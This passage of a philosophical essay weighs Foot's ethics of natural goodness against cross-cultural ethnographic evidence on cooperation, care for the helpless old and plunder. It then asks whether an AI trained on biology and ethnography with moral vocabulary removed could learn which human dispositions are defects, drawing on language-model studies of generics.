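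Curry and colleagues agreed with Wong that a fulfilling life involves more than cooperation, but replied that only the cooperative part is moral. Foot draws the line elsewhere, since she also counts imprudence as a defect of will. In their reply to Bloom, which matters more here, Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn harm when it undermines cooperation, approve of it as punishment, and regard it as morally neutral in some conflicts between groups. The townspeople might likewise regard robbing their neighbours as morally neutral, and they could do so while keeping a rule against stealing "from your group at least".

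The survey supports the natural-historical judgment that human beings praise those who help their families, return favours and respect property. It doesn't follow that whatever people praise is good. If approval were enough to make something good, vengefulness would be a virtue and a good human being might own slaves. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and they note that societies varied in who could own what, including whether people could own other people.

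The survey helps Foot indirectly. Paying debts and fulfilling contracts fall under reciprocity, which people valued in all six regions, as we would expect if Anscombe is right about what promises do for people. (We can't say how many of the 43 societies valued keeping one's word, because the survey also counted revenge as reciprocity.) This evidence adds to Anscombe's argument, which already explains why keeping promises matters. We have no such argument for deference to superiors, so finding it in 35 societies gives us little reason to call it a virtue.

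### Dependence and shared experience

Alasdair MacIntyre starts from human needs rather than from what people approve of. In *After Virtue* (1981), he tried to revive Aristotle's ethics without Aristotle's biology, but by *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he thought he had been wrong to suppose that ethics could be independent of biology. He complained that moral philosophers usually write as if everyone were a healthy adult, and mention the sick and disabled only as people whom healthy adults might help. He points out, as Hursthouse does when she defends charity, that almost everyone is helpless at some time.

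MacIntyre argues that we become able to reason for ourselves only because others looked after us when we could give nothing back. We usually can't give those people the same care in return. My parents cared for me as a baby, but the person who needs my care may be a neighbour's disabled child. Human life therefore depends on networks in which people give to some and receive from others, without tracking whether the two balance. These networks need what MacIntyre calls virtues of acknowledged dependence, including generosity in response to need and a willingness to accept help gracefully.

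The research on childhood fits this argument well. MacIntyre also partly answers the question about the plundering town. He says each of us needs to know that others will attend to our most urgent needs because of how great those needs are, not how closely we are related. People we could rely on in this way would also see a stranger's need as a reason to help. If the townspeople can ignore a wounded stranger, perhaps they can't fully rely on one another when illness leaves one of them with no friends and nothing to offer.

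MacIntyre's argument is the most promising one against the town so far, but it depends on a psychological claim that may be false. Many people seem able to be devoted to everyone in their own group and indifferent to everyone outside it. A study of how such groups treat their friendless or disabled members would help test the claim. If they treat these members as well as other groups do, the argument doesn't show what is wrong with plunder.

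Martha Nussbaum uses cross-cultural evidence differently. In "Non-Relative Virtues" (1988), she argues that people in every culture face the same kinds of situation, which she calls spheres of experience. Everyone is in danger of injury and death, has bodily appetites, and lives with others among limited resources. Everyone has to act somehow in each sphere, so we can ask what acting well would be. "Courage" is at first just a name for responding well to danger, whatever that turns out to involve. If a Homeric warrior and a Quaker give different accounts of courage, they therefore disagree about the same thing, and one may be nearer the truth.

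The evidence from the 60 societies supports Nussbaum's claim that people everywhere deal with danger, kinship and the division of goods. But the spheres are a list of questions rather than answers. Callicles could agree that everyone has to deal with limited resources and say that the strong deal with them well by taking the most. Clewell groups Nussbaum's naturalism with McDowell's and Hursthouse's rather than with Foot's. That seems right, because Nussbaum doesn't expect a description of the human species to settle the argument between the warrior and the Quaker.

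### Can a concept of human nature guide anyone?

Many philosophers of biology would say that nobody should expect this. Lewens (2024), reviewing Matteo Mameli's *Why Human Nature Matters* and Marco Nathan's *The Quest for Human Nature*, describes several attempts to define human nature in terms a biologist could accept. Edouard Machery defines human nature as the properties that humans tend to have as a result of evolution, which excludes traits that only a minority has and traits that spread purely because people learned them from each other. Cecilia Heyes allows some learning but includes only the mechanisms behind typical human thought and behaviour. Grant Ramsey defines human nature as the whole collection of patterns in how human lives develop.

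None of these notions of human nature could replace the human form in Foot's theory. On Machery's definition, promising would probably not belong to human nature, because people learn it from one another, while a tendency to favour one's own group might well belong. Ramsey's patterns include those of cruel lives as well as kind ones. In 2012, Lewens drew a similar lesson for debates about human enhancement. He argued that people have already changed human nature many times, in the permissive sense he considers biologically respectable, so it is no objection to a new technology that it would change human nature.

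Nathan also rejects the definitions that biologists could accept, but he thinks we can't discuss racial justice, gender equality or enhancement without some idea of shared humanity. He calls human nature an "epistemological indicator", roughly a term that points to a subject worth investigating and loses its purpose if defined more precisely. Lewens replies that we can often do without the term. Instead of asking whether to change human nature, we can ask whether to improve attention or cardiovascular fitness, in whom, and how. A tax incentive to put less sugar in drinks raises different questions from editing an embryo's genes.

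Mameli's proposal is closer to what neo-Aristotelians do in practice. He thinks an account of human nature describes what we fundamentally are and serves as a "channel of communication" between knowledge about people and their social and political goals. Which traits count as fundamental depends partly on those goals. Mameli even suggests that our common humanity may be something to construct, by giving everyone the conditions in which they could develop certain traits. Lewens agrees that we need such a channel but would rather call it "the human condition", because talk of a "nature" encourages people to look for something fixed inside each individual.

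Foot would have to resist the idea that our goals determine which traits matter, because the standard would then no longer come from the life form itself. Lewens's projectivism raises the same difficulty for her. But the sceptics mainly object to a general concept of human nature, and Anscombe's argument about promises uses only facts about how people can get one another's help.

Schwartz argues that Foot can't provide a useful framework for settling moral disputes because we aren't in a position to give a reasonably comprehensive account of human nature. That may be true, but we can know what an oak's roots do without a comprehensive account of oaks, and Foot can likewise defend one virtue at a time. She can't leave out the idea of living well, though, because anyone who says that people need promises or care has to say what they need them for.

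### Looking after the helpless old

Care for old people who can no longer look after themselves is a good test of how much the evidence can tell us about the human form. The anthropologist Harriet Rosenberg studied this care among the !Kung of the Kalahari, where old people complained loudly and often that their relatives neglected them. Yet she found that others brought food, water and firewood to those who couldn't fetch their own. The complaints seem to have been a way of keeping the help coming.

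To get from her report to the claim that such care is a virtue, we could argue like this:

| Step | What supports it | Does it need an evaluative premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Younger !Kung bring food and water to frail old people. | Observation | No |
| They are looking after them. | Interpretation of what they do and say | No moral one, but we need to know what a frail body requires |
| Human beings look after their helpless old. | Comparison with other societies | Partly: we must say why abandonment is a departure from how human beings live |
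| Helpless old people need this care to live well. | Medicine, and what old people say | Yes: their comfort and company are part of the human good |
| They can rely on care only if some people treat helplessness itself as a reason to help. | Facts about what the old can offer in return | No |
| Someone who is indifferent to them has a defective will. | Thompson's rule, applied to how people reason | Yes: responding to this reason is part of reasoning well |

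Comparison with other societies raises a problem. Allan Holmberg, who lived with the Sirionó of Bolivia in the 1940s, reported that they left behind people who were too old or ill to keep up when the band moved. We might see this as the effect of hardship, like a jellyfish hitting a rock, since the Sirionó were often hungry and had to keep moving. We could test that explanation without making a moral judgment, by finding out whether such groups look after their old when they settle down and have enough to eat. But hardship may not explain every case. An Aché man in Paraguay told Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado that he used to kill old women as a matter of custom, although the Aché were exceptionally generous in sharing meat.

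If hardship doesn't explain why the Aché killed old women, then killing the old and caring for them are both human practices, and we can't choose between them by counting the societies that follow each. We would have to ask what each practice does for people, and an Aché man could answer that killing the old made life easier for everyone else. We can object that it was bad for the old women only if we count them among the people whose good matters.

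The survival of the species doesn't require us to care for helpless old people. Some old people look after grandchildren or remember where to find water in a drought, but by the time someone is helpless she may do neither. If we judge humans as we judge oaks, by what serves survival and reproduction, it is hard to see what caring for her is for. Foot would say that human good is different, and that it includes being safe and having company at the end of one's life. Most people will agree, and an old woman who is afraid of being left behind could tell them why, but this is an evaluation that can't be read off the field reports.

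The step from helplessness to motives is more secure. An old woman can't repay her carers, threaten them or count on everyone's affection. She may have property to leave, or the state may pay for nurses, but a nurse who cares only about her wages will neglect a patient who can't complain. So if we accept that the old woman's good matters, we have a strong reason to want people who respond to her need itself. Anscombe's argument about promises is the same, except that promises benefit the people who must keep them, so even Callicles can see their point. He may see no point in caring for an old woman who can do nothing for him, unless he thinks about his own old age.

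The last step requires more than the fact that such people are useful to the old. Lott held that the human form includes treating certain facts as reasons, and an ethnographer can record which facts people treat as reasons. She can report that the !Kung treat an old man's hunger as a reason to bring him food, and that the Aché didn't always see an old woman's life as a reason to spare her. But someone with no view about whether an old woman's fear matters couldn't learn from any number of ethnographies which group was reasoning well.

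## Could an AI learn these facts without being taught morality?

Suppose engineers gave an AI every biology textbook and every ethnography, but never told it that cruelty is wrong or that people ought to keep their promises. If vice is a natural defect, the AI might learn to recognise a callous man much as a vet learns to recognise a lame wolf. That would be convenient, since people disagree about which moral opinions an AI should have. But the AI might instead study the !Kung and the Aché forever without learning which of them reasoned well about how to treat old people.

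Philosophers don't seem to have applied Foot's theory to machine learning. Two works come close, but neither is about natural goodness. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI systems that support human flourishing, but it draws on research into well-being and leaves much of what counts as flourishing to users' own choices. *EudAImonia* (Rusnak and Seals, 2025) applies virtue ethics to deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. The answers in this table are therefore inferences from what neo-Aristotelians and their critics have written about human knowledge.

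| How people know the human form | What follows for an AI |
|---|---|
| By observation, as the expert knows the umbrella jelly | It could learn the facts as a naturalist does, without moral teaching. |
| From within an ethical outlook, as Hursthouse thinks | It would first have to take up an ethical outlook. |
| Partly without observation, because they are human themselves, as Thompson thinks | It would have to take people's word for some of the facts. |

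### Can a machine understand that the bobcat breeds in spring?

If people know the human form by observation, an AI could learn what human beings need and how they meet those needs, as a Martian with a telescope might, and then apply Thompson's rule to individuals. Most current systems would learn this by reading other people's observations, which isn't a serious difficulty because a jellyfish expert also relies on her colleagues' reports.

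The AI would, however, have to understand natural-historical judgments, which aren't about all or most members of a kind. A *language model*, a program trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, might seem unable to do this, because it seems able to learn only what usually goes with what. Researchers have tested language models on *generics*, general statements without a word like "all" or "most". Some generics, such as "cars have radios", aren't about living things, but a model that couldn't understand generics probably couldn't understand Thompson's judgments either.

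Early work concentrated on exceptions. In *Penguins Don't Fly*, Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022) built a system that produced about 19,000 cases in which about 650 generics held or failed, with greater precision than the language model GPT-3. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) asked models whether birds fly, told them that penguins don't, and asked again. The models often changed their answers even when the added sentence was irrelevant ("Hoes can be used to cut grass") or supported the generic ("Owls fly").

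A distinction closer to Thompson's separates what is true of a thing because of its kind from what is merely common. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, had 84 people rate 208 statements from −3 (false) to 3 (true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" scored 2.6. With the same rewording, the score for having passengers fell further, from 1.8 to 0.6. Six language models from 2018 and 2019 largely failed to make this distinction once the researchers controlled for how common each property was. GPT-3.5 barely distinguished the two kinds of statement, but GPT-4 did so clearly. Some psychologists had argued that nobody could learn the distinction from associations between words, since no grammatical feature marks it. GPT-4's success suggests that a model can learn it from text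 alone.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of inference. From "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", we can reasonably infer that Chuck is cute, but not with certainty. The best models got over 96% of the uncontroversial problems right. But models that were good at accepting reasonable conclusions tended to be bad at recognizing that these weren't certain, as if "cats" meant "all cats". Asking good models to reason step by step often made them worse, and one of their mistakes was to treat an exception as a counterexample. A model that made this mistake with a three-legged armadillo would reject the general claim that armadillos have four legs, and so would never discover that the animal was missing one.

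The test doesn't cover Thompson's rule itself. In one of the test's patterns, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, but Tweety doesn't fly. The correct answer is only that we can't conclude that Tweety flies. Thompson would also conclude that Tweety is defective, if flying plays a part in the life of Tweety's kind.

Later results are more encouraging. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) took an experiment done with children and repeated it on ten models that work with both pictures and text. The children heard that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" have an unfamiliar property, then said whether a particular bear has it. They were most confident after "all bears", less confident after "bears", and least confident after "some bears". Only two of the models passed the preliminary tests, but both showed the same pattern.

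Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked what makes a model accept a generic. They started from a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to people's ratings of statements such as "ducks lay eggs":

acceptability = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

Here *P* is how common the property is within the kind, from 0 to 100, and *C* is how strongly it distinguishes the kind from similar ones, from −3 to 3. Raising *P* from 10 to 90 raises the predicted rating from about −1.4 to 1.8 when *C* is 0, but only from about 1.2 to 2.4 when *C* is 2.5. This is why people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do.

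The twelve models, two of them from 2026, combined the two factors much as people do, though less clearly. They also preferred properties that they rated as characteristic of the kind. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are right-handed. But a model's judgment of whether the statement was true mattered most.

So current models can handle the grammar that Thompson describes, but that isn't enough for Foot. For example, "blue tits have a blue patch" should score well on the formula, because the patch is common among blue tits and helps to distinguish them from other birds, but a high score doesn't show whether a bird without the patch is defective. A better test would describe an unfamiliar animal's life and ask which missing features would be defects. Nothing seems to prevent a model from passing it, since biology textbooks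 explain what roots, kidneys and tails do.

### Machine reading of 256 societies

The AI would also have to learn from ethnographies, and a program has already processed many of them. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey of 60 societies, in which researchers had read every paragraph themselves. It used 9,653 paragraphs from the same archive, about 1.6 million words covering 256 societies. The program counted how many words in each paragraph were on lists for the seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.

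The researchers wrote those lists, starting with words and phrases that they and five colleagues associated with each virtue or vice, such as "kept her promise" for reciprocity. They then used a large database of English to find related words and removed the mistakes, such as those caused by the anatomical sense of "member". They also selected only paragraphs that the archive had labelled "Ethics".

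To check the program, they compared its results with the earlier readers' judgments. It was right about 80% of the time, but this figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most paragraphs didn't mention any given value. The readers had found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The program found 110 of these, but it also picked out 469 paragraphs in which the readers had found none. It therefore tended to overestimate how many societies held each value:

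| Value | Readers, 60 societies | Program, same 60 | Program, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocating | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Being brave | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing resources fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The figures for bravery aren't quite comparable, because the program's list also included generosity. Moral words were about as frequent in the 196 newly added societies as in the original 60, and their frequency varied only slightly between regions. Alfano and colleagues reasonably infer that the seven values are about as widespread in both groups.

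But the program didn't discover that people value these things. It found words the researchers had already connected with morality, in paragraphs somebody had classified as about ethics. It also couldn't distinguish "helping your family is good" from "helping your family is bad". The researchers found exceptions only by reading some of the paragraphs themselves. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung attach no value to fighting, and another that the Pashtun encourage children to steal.

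Newer methods rely less on lists written by experts, but still depend on human moral judgment. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, built a successor to those lists from the judgments of many members of the public. In *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025), AI models worked out moral categories themselves, but they did so from lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment. To find out what an AI could learn without any moral teaching, we would have to remove the moral judgments from the text it learns from.

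### Taking out the moral words

Suppose engineers train a language model only on biology and field reports, with all moral vocabulary removed. They then describe new cases to it and ask whether anything in them is defective, a word the model learned from texts about kidneys.

The engineers would first have to decide which words are moral. The list of family words that Alfano and colleagues used includes "clan", so a filter based on it would delete that word from anthropology texts. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* uses a different list, based on a rival theory, with a category for care and harm that contains "compassion" and "brutality". *Moral Association Graph* counts "unhealthy" and "death" as moral words, though biologists can hardly avoid them. The filter would therefore remove different words depending on the theory of morality behind it. Suppose the engineers use a narrow filter that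 deletes words such as "wrong", "ought", "duty", "virtue" and "cruel" but keeps "healthy", "neglect" and "care".

The word "healthy" would still convey many evaluations. A healthy kidney does what kidneys do in that kind of animal, and the model could learn this without learning anyone's moral opinions. It could then infer that a zebra with failing kidneys is defective. The word is more likely to reflect moral opinions when writers apply it to how people behave, as when doctors diagnosed a disease in enslaved people who ran away.

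A bobcat that leaves her young cubs unfed neglects them, but a butterfly that lays her eggs and flies off doesn't, because caterpillars can look after themselves. Using the word "neglect" correctly requires knowing how the animal lives, and the word implies that the parent has fallen short. So a model that understood it would already have both a natural-historical judgment and a judgment that the parent is defective. Its training data would also include the fact that human babies depend on others for years. The model could then conclude that a father who lets his baby starve is defective, even if no sentence in its training data had called this wrong.

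Foot's theory predicts this sort of inference, but the inference works less well for the old. One ethnographer might write that the Sirionó "neglected" people who couldn't keep up, and another that they "left them behind". The two could agree about everything that happened and still disagree about what the Sirionó owed those people. A model that learned from the first report would learn the writer's moral opinion as if it were a fact. Plunder raises the same problem. According to one ethnographer whom Alfano and colleagues quote, the Bedouin see stealing an enemy's cattle as a feat to be proud of, not as robbery. Another writer could describe the same raid as robbery.

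"Care" can mean looking after someone or being concerned about what happens to them. The model could infer from filtered reports of !Kung people bringing water to the frail that some people treat helplessness as a reason to help, but not that these people reason better than those who don't.

The engineers could also filter out these three words. A report would then say that a mother didn't feed her cubs for three days and that two of them died. The model could probably recover the idea of neglect, because the text would still show that bobcat mothers feed their cubs and that unfed cubs die. GPT-4 learned a distinction that English doesn't mark, so a missing word needn't be a serious obstacle. But a model can recover an evaluation this way only if facts in the text support it, such as facts about growth, survival and reproduction.

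Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer on the Garifuna, a people of the Caribbean coast of Central America, whose word *agriaha* means to nourish a child or sustain it with life-giving support. When children grow up, the responsibility reverses and they have to support their parents. Without the language of rules and obligations, the report still describes parents feeding their children and grown children later feeding their parents. The model can learn that food helps a child grow up and perhaps have children, and that it keeps an old man alive. But it has no basis for classifying a daughter who stops feeding her father as defective, unless it already counts his life and comfort among the things that human beings need from one another.

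Promises should be an easier case. Many people would call "promise" a moral word, so the filter might remove it, but the reports would still describe people who say they will come tomorrow and neighbours who plan their harvest around it. From these reports the model could infer what happens when people can't rely on one another's word. That is most of what Anscombe's argument requires, though it also requires the assumption that getting the harvest in is good for people, which is hardly controversial and resembles the assumption that water is good for a plant.

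If these predictions are right, the filtered model would condemn starving a baby and probably breaking promises, but would give no firm verdict on abandoning the old or robbing strangers. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and comparing their verdicts. If the filtered model also condemned indifference to the old, and could support its verdict with facts that people with different moral opinions accept, that would be good evidence for Foot's view.

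### Starting from somebody's outlook

On Hursthouse's view, the filtered model couldn't learn what makes a human being good, because it would have no ethical beliefs to start from.

Most existing language models have already had a good deal of moral teaching, whether or not anyone intended it. In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) extracted judgments about right and wrong from a model of human text by comparing how strongly it connected questions such as "Should I kill people?" with positive and negative answers. Developers also train models directly on what people find acceptable. For example, DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow on rules that included not lying and not pretending to have a body.

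The AI may not have to *hold* an ethical outlook, though. An anthropologist can learn to predict what a Pashtun man will regard as an insult without thinking that the man should avenge it. If understanding an outlook is enough, people could give the AI their moral opinions as evidence about themselves, as they might give it their beliefs about ghosts. But Hursthouse wants people to decide which of their ethical beliefs to keep, not only to describe them. To make that decision, the AI would have to treat some beliefs as true, at least provisionally, and use them to criticise others.

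An AI might be unusually good at the factual part of this work. A father who thinks fathers should never be tender may not know what happens to boys who get no affection, whereas an AI could compare studies from many countries. It could also test MacIntyre's argument by checking whether people who live by plundering strangers look after the friendless members of their own group. But evidence gives us a reason to give up a belief only if we care about what it shows. The father, for example, has to want his sons to be able to trust people. An AI that started from Callicles' outlook could use the same studies to raise more effective tyrants.

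On this account, the AI can't learn these facts without moral teaching. Its teachers would have to choose the AI's starting point, and it could later discover that some of what they taught was wrong.

### Taking people's word for it

Thompson thinks each human being has some knowledge of the human form from within. An AI isn't alive, so on his account it has no life form. It couldn't reason from "I am in pain" to a fact about human beings, even if it produced that sentence. It would have to learn such facts by watching people or by believing what they tell it.

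Learning from testimony isn't generally a defect. Nobody remembers being born, but most of us know our birthdays because our parents told us. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know from her patients that they hurt. So if human beings know from within that they feel pain, an AI can know it too, from their testimony.

Relying on testimony seems worse in ethics than in other subjects. Suppose a man refrains from tormenting a child only because a friend has told him that it's wrong. He has the right belief, but he doesn't see the child's pain as a reason. On Lott's view this is a serious failing, because grasping such reasons is part of living well as a human being. If that standard comes from the human form, it doesn't apply to an AI, which lacks that form. Relying on people's word is then no more a natural defect in an AI than being unable to feel damp is in a hygrometer. We should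 judge the AI, like the hygrometer, by whether its output is accurate.

Whether an AI could learn these facts from what people tell it depends on the subject. An old woman who says she is afraid of being left behind is a very good witness to her own fear. Ethnographies contain a lot of such testimony, and most of it would survive the filter. People are much less reliable about justice. Callicles and a faithful friend could sincerely disagree about it, and in many centuries most people would have told the AI that slavery was acceptable.

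Thompson thinks each of us must rely on our upbringing. An AI has no human upbringing, so it needs another way to decide whom to believe. It could prefer witnesses whose claims fit what people need from one another, but then it would be relying on observation to correct the testimony. Or its developers could tell it which people are wise, but then they would be teaching it morality. Testimony therefore gives the AI an independent way to learn facts about pain and fear, but not facts about justice.

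### Knowing the facts and acting well

Aristotle called the ability to see what to do in a particular situation *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. The philosophers Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that no AI can have it. They accept for the sake of argument that engineers could train a machine to have good habits, but they think it would never get beyond the morality of a nice teenager. Their argument goes roughly like this:

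1. A trained machine can act only on rules or on generalizations from its training examples.
2. Situations differ so much that no rule or generalization picks out the wise action in all of them.
3. A practically wise person can still see what to do.
4. So practical wisdom is something that a trained machine can't have.

In one of Groff and Symons's examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day. Then he gets a chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life, but he would have to stay away overnight. Some people, probably including Foot, would forgive him for going. Groff and Symons expect a machine to treat the promise as binding no matter what, as an adolescent might.

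Groff and Symons's expectation reflects the systems of the time, such as Sparrow, which had 19 rules and no way to decide between them when they conflicted. They also conclude too quickly that a machine can't learn something from examples because nobody can state a rule for it. Programs have learned to recognise faces, though nobody can state a rule for recognising a friend's face. People also acquire practical wisdom partly from examples, as Aristotle knew. Groff and Symons could reply that wisdom is a power to judge and not a pattern of behaviour, so even a machine that always gave the wise answer might lack it. That may be true, but someone could still take such a machine's advice about the geraniums.

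Their distinction between good habits and wisdom is still useful, because neither is the same as knowing facts about the human form. An AI could know everything human beings need and still not know whether this man should go to the concert, since that depends on how much the band means to him, how easily the colleague could find someone else and exactly what he promised. A machine with good habits might give sound advice most of the time without any concept of a life form.

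Acting well also depends on what one wants. Groff and Symons say that a virtuous person wants to do what is best, but an AI could know what is good for people without wanting it. Callicles could know what his neighbours need and use the knowledge to exploit them. Foot can say that he is reasoning badly for a human being, but she can't say this of an AI, because it isn't human. An AI that understood that the old woman was afraid and ignored her would have no natural defect. People who want it to treat her fear as a reason to help will have to train it to do so, which means teaching it morality.
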